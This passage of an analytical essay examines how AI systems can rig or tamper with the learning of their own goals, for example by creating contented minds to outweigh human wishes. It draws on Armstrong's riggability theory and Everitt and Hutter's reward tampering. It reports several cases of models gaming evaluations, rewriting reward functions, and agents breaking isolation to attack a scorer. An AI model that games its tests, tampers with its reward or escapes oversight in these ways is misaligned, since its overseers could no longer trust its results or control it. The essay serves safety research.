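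*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post, explains this partial converse with the example of a ghost that has a firm view of the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Each answer is exactly as likely as in the middle case, but the ghost's view now determines both parents' answers. The post adds that without the ghost the middle case is fragile, because it requires the child to think "mother banker, father doctor" exactly as likely as the reverse. If the child finds one parent's diary, the two probabilities will almost certainly become unequal, and the child can then rig the process. Finding the ghost's diary would not make rigging possible, because it would change the child's expectations of both parents equally.

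The equivalence can also involve goals that nobody would propose. In the paper's construction, if both parents would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's reward.

### Losing on every goal at once

A riggable process can lead a machine to choose an action that is worse according to every goal it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, and that the child knows the parents will disagree.

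| Action | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal | Goal the child ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either goal, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. The child is comparing the banker's reward in one row with the doctor's reward in the other, which someone with either goal already settled would never do.

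Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads a machine that maximizes its score to accept a guaranteed loss of this kind. A riggable process need not cause such a loss with its current candidate goals. But a process is riggable exactly when its candidate goals could be replaced with others, without changing its structure, so that the best-scoring policy would accept a guaranteed loss on all of them. The defect therefore lies in how the machine acquires its goals, even if its current goals never cause such a loss.

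### Throwing a chess game

Avoiding certain losses is a modest guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, a machine is about to play chess with the goal of winning, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can swap its goals but not its side, so that if it plays white it will want black to win, and if it plays black it will want white to win. The process is unriggable because the machine has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, with or without the swap. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the machine makes the swap and deliberately loses.

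Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015. Suppose the machine that is split between cake and death can make three of one and one of the other, but does not yet know which is the easy one. If it expects to hear that the right thing is the hard one, asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids asking, although cake and death remain equally likely to be right. His remedy was a stricter condition:

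E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h).

C(u) means that goal u is the correct one, a is any action, h is any fact, and E is the machine's expectation. Under the condition, no action may change the expected probability that a goal is correct, even when the machine takes some further fact as given. The chess player breaks this condition because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the chance of wanting white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong did not know how to build a machine that satisfied the condition in general, and he wondered whether it was too strict to be useful.

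Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable does not completely solve the problem either. By the partial converse, the chess player's behaviour also fits an uninfluenceable process, in which a hidden fact determines the colour it should want to win and the "swap" changes the side it plays, so the machine still throws the game. Designers can prove mathematically that a machine is learning about something outside its control, but they still have to choose the right thing for it to learn about.

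*Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post, mentions a subtler form of manipulation. If real learning is slow, a machine might settle its goal at random. If the two possible goals offer rewards of 10 and 1, this earns 5.5 on average, while a machine that stays evenly divided between them can expect only 5, by going for the money. The random choice favours neither goal, so it is not rigging, but it ends the machine's uncertainty without teaching it anything about what people want.

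### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also trained small software agents on a version of the child's problem, set in a grid of 4 by 3 squares. The father is one square west of the starting point, the mother two squares east, the money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money adds 10 to the agent's reward under the banker's goal, and reaching the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's. Every move subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal half weight.

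The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a second agent on what they treated as the correct goal, which was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | Score on the correct goal | Comparison agent's score |
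|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the money is one step away and the mother's answer is certain, but the agent takes five moves for the round trip because its goal changes only if it hears the answer. It ends up at the money anyway, 0.4 worse off by either goal than if it had gone straight there. In the second case, the agent avoids both parents. Because it has asked neither, half of the money still counts, so it expects a reward of 5 minus 0.1 for the move. Medicine is in fact the right goal, so it gets no reward and loses 0.1 for the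 move.

In the third case the process is unriggable, but the father is nearer, so the agent asks him and does badly whenever the parents disagree. The figure of 2.45 depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent would have done nothing wrong. The second case doesn't depend on such a decision, because both parents give the same answer.

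The experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the researchers wrote the goals and the learning rule themselves and a world of twelve squares allows few other strategies. But it also shows that a machine can arrive at this behaviour without any skill at scheming. The agents learned by simple trial and error to avoid an unfavourable answer or to collect one they did not need.

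### From two parents to a population

Under the rule that Moret rejects, the system serves all the beings that will exist after it acts. We can apply the theory by treating those beings as the people the system consults about its goal. Creating minds then corresponds to asking the parent who will give the convenient answer.

| Part of the model | The child | The extrapolation base |
|---|---|---|
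| Candidate goals | Banker or doctor | What humans would want on reflection, or a lit lamp |
| Actions | Ask the mother or ask the father | Create lamp-lovers or create nobody |
| Observation | The parent's answer | The extrapolated volitions of the minds that now exist |
| Learning process | Adopt the answer | Combine the members' volitions |
| Convenient goal | Banker | A lit lamp |

Moret supplies the rule and the easily satisfied minds, and Armstrong and colleagues supply the definitions. Treating a population as the source of the answer is an added step that needs some justification.

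The probabilities in the learning process can also serve as shares of influence, because a goal that is half likely to be right contributes as much to the machine's score as a goal that certainly counts for half. If the aggregation rule averages everyone's satisfaction, each goal's weight is the share of members who hold it. The target is entirely the humans' volition if the system adds no one, but almost entirely a lit lamp if it adds 8 trillion lamp-lovers. The target the system should expect therefore depends on its own actions, which is what makes the learning process riggable. A rule that sums satisfaction fits this account less well, because its weights grow with the population instead of adding up to 1.

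The child's three sets of beliefs also have counterparts:

- If every possible mind, after enough knowledge and reflection, would rank all outcomes in the same way, new members would change nothing. The process would be uninfluenceable, as it is when the parents agree.
- If the system could not predict what its creations would want, and expected their volitions to match the humans' on average, the process would be unriggable but fragile.
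- If the system knows how to make a mind that will still want only a lamp after extrapolation, the process is riggable.

The middle possibility offers little reassurance. A system built to serve extrapolated volitions has to be good at predicting what minds would want on reflection. The better it predicts this, the less likely it is to remain ignorant in the way that unriggability would require.

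The certain loss carries over too. Keeping a lamp lit takes almost nothing, so the system could do it without creating anyone. Suppose it instead creates 8 trillion lamp-lovers, which leaves the humans with nothing and strains the power supply so that the lamp is out 1 per cent of the time. The humans' satisfaction drops from 0.50 to 0, and the lamp's record drops from 1 to 0.99. Both goals are served worse, but the system's score rises from 0.50 to about 0.99 because it now depends almost entirely on the lamp.

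Like the agent that avoids asking, a system may avoid finding out which beings count under a membership rule. Suppose the rule admits a being only after the system has confirmed that the being can have experiences. If the system expects some kind of animal to qualify and to be hard to satisfy, it has a reason never to investigate that animal, while it would investigate the contented digital minds very thoroughly. Moret's standard of a non-negligible chance of sentience makes this less of a problem, since it admits beings without waiting for confirmation.

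Even an unriggable base could have the same problem as the chess game. Suppose humans are evenly divided between two projects, one of which will turn out to be far easier, but nobody yet knows which. The system can create minds only before the answer is known, and it creates an overwhelming number that want whichever project proves easier. Each project still has an expected weight of one half, so nothing is rigged in the formal sense, but the target will always be the easier project.

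*Value learners and wireheading* proposes a quick check of whether a machine that learns from people would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. One could also check whether a system would gain by pressing a button that added new members to its extrapolation base, the group whose values it extrapolates. A system can fail this second check even if it would never tamper with an existing mind.

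### What the model leaves out

Whether Moret's rule counts as riggable depends on how one describes it. In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader objects that a machine whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile is formally unriggable, because nothing it does can alter the goal, yet it would still have every reason to inject the teacher with a smile-inducing drug. One can also describe Moret's rule as a fixed goal of satisfying whoever exists afterwards. The system then has nothing to learn about its goal and nothing to rig, but it makes exactly the same lamp-lovers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a machine's overall scoring function does not reveal whether the learning process behind it is riggable.

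Which of the two descriptions is right depends on what the designers meant. If they wanted the system to find out what people want, a system that manufactures a different answer has rigged the inquiry. If they wanted as much satisfaction as possible, no matter whose, it has not rigged anything, and an objection to the lamp-lovers would have to be ethical.

The definition of riggability also covers many processes that are not dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. By the same standard, a base that admits people as they are born is riggable, since even a new hospital affects who will exist. Most such effects are small and unintended. The definition captures whether a machine can steer a process, but not how far or how easily. The paper leaves open whether some "almost unriggable" processes might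 be a workable compromise.

The model also has no population, only one machine and an environment. Both parents exist whatever the child does, and asking them a question neither helps nor harms them. But creating a mind brings into existence someone who may have a good or bad life, and this affects the score only if one of the candidate goals already takes it into account. Proving that the lamp-lovers rig the target therefore doesn't settle whether their existence would be good.

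## Comparison with reward tampering, and what present systems have done

Moret calls mind creation "reward hacking", a term that covers every way a machine can score well without doing its task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) divide reward hacking into two kinds. A machine games its reward when it exploits a mistake in its scoring rule without changing the rule. It tampers with its reward when it changes the process that produces the score. Tampering makes the objective match the world as it is, so the machine no longer has to change the world to meet the objective.

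Creating minds that love lamps partly fits both descriptions. The system leaves its membership rule as the builders wrote it, but changes what it must serve under that rule. Engineers need to know which description is closer, because a safeguard against one kind of hacking may do nothing against another.

### Three ways to tamper

Everitt and Hutter work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They draw each situation as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the machine's decisions, circles for other events and diamonds for reward. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows information the machine has when it makes that decision.

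The machine can affect only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to do so only if a reward lies further downstream. It may therefore have an incentive to control any event on a path from a decision to a reward, unless every path from that event to the reward runs through the machine's own later decisions. In that case, the event is useful to it only as information. For example, a robot may have a reason to light a dark room so that it can see, but not to prefer one arrangement of the furniture to another.

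Their running example is a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. It earns 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. The figures below assume that one diamond and one rock are within reach, so the robot earns 1 point if it does the task without tampering.

The robot can tamper with the reward function, the formula that turns a state of the world into a score. Two squares of the grid hold the formula's settings, and stepping on a square flips its setting between plus 1 and minus 1. If the robot flips the setting for rocks and brings both objects to the goal area, it scores 2, while the user values the result at 0. In the diagram, a path runs from the decision through the settings to the reward, alongside the intended path through the contents of the goal area.

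An AI system can also tamper with the feedback it learns from. Suppose a robot has to learn which of two kinds of object a user wants by asking someone else, and the user is equally likely to want or not want each kind. An expert answers correctly, while a fool approves of both. Asking the expert earns 1 point on average. Asking the fool earns 2 points by the robot's calculation, but the result is worth 0 to the user on average. The robot's decision about whom to ask affects the feedback, which affects the reward function it learns and therefore the reward.

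Even with a sound formula and honest feedback, the robot can tamper with the formula's inputs. Suppose the reward depends on a camera's view of the nine squares around the robot. The robot can tape pictures of diamonds in front of the lens, walk to the goal area and collect a reward for diamonds that aren't there. The pictures also block its own view, so it does best to memorize the route first. The causal path here runs from the robot's decision, through the camera's view, to the reward.

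### Stuffing the ballot box and enlarging the electorate

A diagram of mind creation would run from the system's decision to the minds that exist, to their combined volitions, and then to the score. Mind creation most resembles feedback tampering, because the system's instructions come from the minds whose volitions are combined.

One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases comes close to an AI creating new minds to change the values it is meant to serve. The city of AItopia puts an AI called AIgov in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. AIgov learns what residents want from preferences they submit through a website. It discovers that it can submit any number of preferences to itself, and it is soon approving all of its own actions, including the approvals, so the residents' preferences hardly count any more.

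AIgov's extra submissions don't come from real people, so the city could stop AIgov by checking each one against a register of residents. Lamp-lovers created by a system would pass such a check if the register admitted every new mind. They exist and want the lamp to stay lit, and the system reports both facts correctly.

Better reasoning about evidence would also stop AIgov, but it would not stop the creation of minds. Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that treats feedback as evidence about what its user really wants, which makes its learning uninfluenceable. Such a robot knows that the fool approves of everything, so it learns nothing from him. If AIgov were built the same way, it would learn nothing about the residents from submissions it had written itself. But a lamp-lover's volition is itself one of the wants that the system must serve, rather than evidence about someone else's, so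 a perfect reasoner would count it in full.

The table lists one safeguard against each kind of tampering and applies it to created minds.

| What the system tampers with | Safeguard | Effect on mind creation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Keep the system away from the code that computes its score | None, because the code stays the same |
| Feedback | Treat feedback as evidence, and discount whatever the system produced itself | None, because the new minds' wants are part of what it must serve |
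| Inputs | Base the score on what the system believes about the world, instead of on what a sensor shows | None, because the system correctly believes that the new minds exist and are satisfied |

The safeguards have weaknesses even against ordinary tampering. Everitt and Hutter expect a capable enough machine to get around most barriers between it and its code. Treating feedback as evidence works only if the designers correctly describe how reliable each source is. If they rated the expert and the fool as equally reliable, the robot might consult both and average their answers.

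### Whether "tampering" is the right word

Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from other changes partly by who started them. A safe machine should accept its users' revisions to the objective as correction, but it is tampering if the machine revises the objective to raise its own score. Mind creation looks like tampering by this test. Humans also change whose values the AI serves when they have children, but they make that decision themselves.

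The lamp-lovers' sincerity does not rule out tampering either. Everitt and Hutter's examples of feedback tampering include a social network that wears down a user's intellectual integrity until he likes what it serves him, which they mark as possibly real. They also include a hypothetical agent that gives its user unlimited access to a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. Both cases count as tampering because of how the approval came about, even if it is entirely genuine by the end.

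In both cases, however, the person wanted something else beforehand. Extrapolation might restore some of what he lost, because it would account for the drug's effect on him. A lamp-lover has no earlier wants to recover. If anyone has a complaint about its creation, the humans do, because their share of the target has shrunk even though nobody has altered their minds.

A second argument against calling this tampering is that the rule Moret rejects can be read as a fixed goal of satisfying whoever exists after the system acts. On that reading, a system that creates new minds exploits a badly written rule without changing it, which Everitt and Hutter call gaming.

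Everitt and Hutter's diagrams are not enough to settle whether creating new minds counts as reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter define a tampering incentive as an incentive to control something on a path from a decision to the reward. Taken literally, this includes the diamonds in the goal area, which the robot is supposed to move, so someone has to say which paths are intended. Everitt and Hutter do so by asking what the user values, which is diamonds in the goal area and not particular settings in a formula. In Moret's case, the designers would have to say whether the population is part of the world that the system should improve or part of the standard for judging the improvement, because the phrase "all the beings that would exist" makes it both.

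"Gaming" is the more accurate word for what the system does under that rule, although the original members suffer the same harm as AItopia's residents. If the builders had instead restricted the base to particular people, and the system had got its creations onto the list, "tampering" would fit fully. The choice of word matters in practice because engineers who expect tampering will look for altered code, false feedback and blocked sensors, and an honest audit of the lamp-lovers' world would find none of them.

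Mind creation is also harder to undo than most tampering. Everitt and Hutter want machines to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that users may later object to, such as building helper agents that nobody can switch off. An engineer can reset a flipped setting, but reversing the creation of eight trillion minds would mean ending their lives, regardless of what people turned out to owe them. By then, their values would also carry nearly all the weight in the AI's target.

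### What systems do when they can affect their scores

AI models have already influenced the people or systems that evaluate them. Everitt and Hutter cite a 2017 case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human viewer as if it were holding the object. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials on new tasks, but neither retraining the models nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

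These results are now dated, and the 2024 experiment was artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that such a curriculum of gameable tasks may not arise naturally. It judges that a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, on reasoning models that game their tasks, makes the behaviour "weakly plausible", and that the two studies together give a weak but consistent signal.

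*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests whether language models exploit the inputs to their score, using text versions of small test worlds that other researchers built in 2017. In one world, an agent can water tomatoes or go to a place from which every tomato looks watered. The observed score counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both.

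GPT-5-mini's results are consistent with exploiting the false view, but they don't show that it intended to. The prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, and a model that fully exploited the false view could have scored about 55. Safe behaviour was also easy to misread. In another of the worlds, a Qwen model appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models to maximize the observed score, which reliably widened the gap between the two scores by raising the observed one without improving the hidden one.

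Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that required software tools and recorded how often they took an illegitimate shortcut. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both Claude models still completed more than 86 per cent of the tasks. Some models tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them.

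*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, highlights DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in only 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the same model after further reinforcement learning, so the extra training may account for most of the difference between their rates, though this is only one comparison within one family of models. The survey does not conclude that larger models cheat more, because the rates also depend on how much of the scoring a model can inspect and on how the researchers define an exploit.

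### A score that depends on how one treats cheating

In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR could not settle on an estimate of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate is based on more than 100 coding tasks, and METR normally counts rule-breaking as failure.

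| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as expected. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, though it thinks prompts and the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

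In Everitt and Hutter's terms, most of this is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the model found ways to pass tests without changing what a pass meant. METR warns that its post should not be treated as fully independent oversight, since OpenAI had the right to approve it before publication, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already spent days working together to fool or tamper with the scorer, which they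 wrongly believed would check how they had reached their results.

Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. An agent that cannot succeed honestly has little to lose by tampering with the scorer. A system whose human members are very hard to satisfy would be in a similar position, since it would have the most to gain from adding members who are easier to satisfy.

The finding about motive is tentative. The investigators (two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization) had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

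### Whether models follow the scorer or the people behind it

Cheating alone doesn't show what a model is aiming for. A model's grader is the automated process that scores its work. When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims for what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by giving a model false beliefs about its grader.

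Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, with about 300 trials in each condition.

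| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version relied far more on the grader's apparent preferences. In separate tests of coding style, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

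The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the version the public used. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognize such experiments as tests and choose what they think the tester wants. A model that obeys its grader has not tried to change the grader. The researchers expect that a reward-seeking model might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the reward process, but the promise experiment gave models no opportunity to do so.

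They note that a model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and that their method does not distinguish between the two. The score-seeker that makes lamp-lovers has the first motive and the telescope-builder has the second, so the experiment cannot show which kind of system current training is more likely to produce.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that learned to exploit the scoring of coding tasks in Anthropic's real training environments later misbehaved on unrelated tasks. A habit of exploiting test software might therefore carry over to a system with a much broader target, though the experiment did not test this.

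### From a scorer to a population

None of these studies reports a system that created minds, or even simpler agents, to change its own target. The July agents recruited one another and so gained extra labour, but OpenAI had started all of them, and no agent's score depended on what the others wanted.

The evidence makes one part of Moret's scenario more credible. Some present systems, when they can, tamper with the source of their score instead of doing the task, and at least one form of training made a model more attentive to its grader. The rest of the scenario remains untested. A program that checks answers is very different from a population whose wants define the goal, and none of these models could create a being whose wants would count.

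Researchers could test a simplified version without creating any minds. They could put a language model in charge of a simulated town, score it on the residents' average satisfaction, and let it add residents, each only a table entry with a stated wish. They could then vary how hard the existing residents are to satisfy, and see whether the model adds contented newcomers more often when satisfying the existing residents is harder. They could also tell the model that the town's purpose is to serve the people already living there, but leave the scoring rule unchanged. If the model still filled the town with contented newcomers, it would be following the score against its builders' stated purpose.

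## Whether adding satisfied minds makes things better

A system that fills the world with contented minds might have improved it. If the new minds are real and get what they want, someone who cares about satisfaction has no obvious reason to object, though Moret calls the result a disaster. Scott Alexander made this point in 2010 in a comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a story in which Dr. Evil outvotes humanity with copies of himself. "This isn't a bug in CEV, it's a bug in the universe," he wrote. He argued that once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become important to give Dr. Evil what he wants. Alexander had proposed deleting the copies and withdrew that proposal after Wei Dai objected, but the objection did not refute this argument.

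Whether the diagnosis is right depends on how good the new lives are and on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people.

### How good a lamp-lover's life is

In the earlier example, a lamp-lover whose lamp is lit scores 1, the same as a human who has everything he wants. But population ethics compares welfare, meaning how well a life goes for whoever lives it, and a mind can have everything it wants and still have little welfare.

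Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, discusses three kinds of theory about welfare, including hedonistic and objective list theories. On hedonistic theories, a life goes better the happier it is. A lamp-lover gains only if it enjoys something, and wanting a lamp to be lit is not enjoyment. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. A lamp-lover would have hardly any of these.

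Desire-fulfilment theories look most favourable to the idea that adding satisfied minds makes things better, but Parfit rejects the simplest of them. He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting her to be cured. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. He says it isn't plausible that her recovery makes his life go better. He therefore considers a narrower theory that counts only people's desires about their own lives. A lamp-lover's only desire is about a lamp rather than its own life, so on this theory the system could fulfil that desire eight trillion times without benefiting anyone.

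A system could answer these doubts by making minds with richer lives, which would use more resources. To see how much quality of life matters, let w be the welfare of each new mind, on a scale where 1 is a fully satisfied human life and 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The table compares a world where 8 billion humans have a welfare of 0.50 each with one where the system has used all the resources to make 8 trillion lamp-lovers. The humans are still alive in the second world, but their welfare is 0.

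| View | What makes a world better | How high w must be for the lamp-lovers' world to be better |
|---|---|---|
| Total | A larger sum of welfare | Above 0.0005 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 0.2 | A larger sum, after subtracting 0.2 for every life | Above 0.2005 |
| Average | Higher average welfare | Above 0.5005 |
| Person-affecting | Benefits to people who exist in either case | No value is high enough |
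| Antifrustrationist | Less frustration of preferences | No value is high enough |

### Adding up and averaging

The total view can favor the new lives even if they are barely worth living. At a w of 0.001, they would add up to 8 billion, twice what the humans had. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the general result that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. He also describes a version within one life, where someone can have either fifty superb years or an unlimited number of years with nothing bad and a few small pleasures each day. If we simply add up the good in each day, the long life eventually contains more, but Parfit doesn't believe it is the better life.

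The total view still has defenders, partly because it explains why human extinction would be a loss. Matthew Rendall holds that the strongest reason to keep life on earth going is that a world is better with more worthwhile lives in it. Some philosophers accept this but try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking good lives so far above mediocre ones that no number of mediocre lives could outweigh a good one. Rendall replies that this ranking does not solve the mere addition paradox.

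The paradox arises from two steps that each look harmless. Suppose a windfall lets the system create 8 billion modestly contented minds without taking anything from the humans. Nobody is worse off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how the world has got worse. The humans now have much more than the newcomers, so sharing resources more equally looks like an improvement if it also raises average welfare across the two groups. But the humans end up with less than they had at the start, and by repeating the two steps a system could reach an immense population with lives barely worth living, without ever proposing to take everything from anyone.

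The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living lower the average. It would protect the humans from an AI that creates minds with such lives, but not from one that creates minds with good lives. It also has implications that few people accept. If everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

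Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level above zero. A designer could try to exclude lamp-lovers by raising that level, but the system could respond by creating minds with better lives. Lives below the higher level would also count as making the world worse, even when they are good for the people who live them. If the level is 0.2, adding a hundred people with welfare of 0.1 lowers the total by 10, while adding five people in torment, at −1 each, lowers it by only 6. On this view, it would be better to add the five in torment.

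On all three views, adding the lamp-lovers makes things better as long as their lives are good enough, and a capable system could probably ensure that. Alexander's diagnosis is therefore right on any of these views if the new minds have enough welfare.

### Views on which new minds add nothing

Person-affecting views start from the idea that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for this approach, which favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, describes a version he calls the prior existence view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. On this view, the lamp-lovers' contentment is no reason to create them, and the humans' loss is a decisive reason not to.

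Singer considers the prior existence view inadequate because of an example from Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that a harmless pill will prevent a defect that would significantly lower her child's quality of life, but she does not take it. Another woman learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but she does not wait. The two seem to have acted equally wrongly. But the second woman can tell her child that waiting would have produced somebody else, and that the child's life is still worth living. It is hard to explain what she did wrong on the prior existence view.

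The same gap would appear in the design of digital minds. Suppose a company will build either contented workers or slightly cheaper ones whose lives are only just worth living. No worker would exist under both plans, so the prior existence view gives the company no reason to choose the contented ones for their own sake. Although the view gives firm grounds for rejecting the lamp-lovers, it gives none here for condemning the careless creation of minds.

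Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, gives different grounds for denying that the lamp-lovers make things better. He assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. In an example that Dietz quotes, somebody paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree were red. Fehige asks whether this has done Kate a favour. The lamp-lovers' case is similar, except that Kate existed before she took the pill.

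If we count each person's shortfall from full satisfaction as frustration, the humans begin with 4 billion units of it and end with 8 billion, while the lamp-lovers add none, so the world becomes twice as bad. If the lamp were out 1 per cent of the time and the lamp-lovers' satisfaction fell accordingly, they would add 80 billion units, ten times the most that the humans could contribute. On this view, making vast numbers of minds can't improve the world and could make it much worse. But the view also implies that it would have been better if no human had ever lived, because every human life contains some frustration. A system that accepted it would have a reason to prevent further births.

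Singer's account of preferences is similar. People do not make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. This would explain why it seems wrong to have a child who will be miserable, while nobody seems obliged to have one who will be happy.

Singer was replying to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had raised a question much like Alexander's point. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire cannot outweigh it too. Singer answered that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a preference in order to satisfy it is in itself neither good nor bad.

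He admits that the ledger alone implies it would have been better if none of us had been born, since even the best realistic life leaves some desires unsatisfied. He therefore adds values that do not depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, love and knowledge. He thinks it obvious that a universe of happy sheep would be better than one without sentient life. By the same reasoning, lamp-lovers would add something if they enjoyed the light, but not if they merely wanted it.

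McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this combination is unstable. If pleasure and similar goods can outweigh frustrated preferences, enough happy new people could outweigh one person's wish to go on living. If these goods can never outweigh frustrated preferences, it is wrong to have children, because every child will have some frustrated preferences. With eight trillion minds, the lamp-lovers' pleasure could outweigh everything the humans want unless Singer gives existing preferences almost absolute priority.

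McMahan also denies that the ledger applies to all desires. People begin life with no desires, so if acquiring and satisfying a desire only returned them to neutral, satisfying desires could never make a life good. He accepts the ledger for conditional desires, a term he takes from Bernard Williams for desires whose satisfaction matters only if the person is going to stay alive. Thirst is often one of these. Categorical desires give a person a reason to go on living in order to satisfy them, and McMahan thinks that creating and satisfying them makes a life better. He adds that striving after a goal is often part of what makes a life good.

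This defence of new desires probably does not extend to lamp-lovers. The lamp can stay lit whether or not a given lamp-lover is alive, so the wish gives the lamp-lover no reason to go on living. The lamp-lover also has nothing to strive for, since the system has already granted its wish.

### The addict who never goes without

Parfit has a well-known example in which adding up satisfied desires gives the wrong answer even for one person. He is attacking theories he calls summative, which give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to its strength, and add up the numbers.

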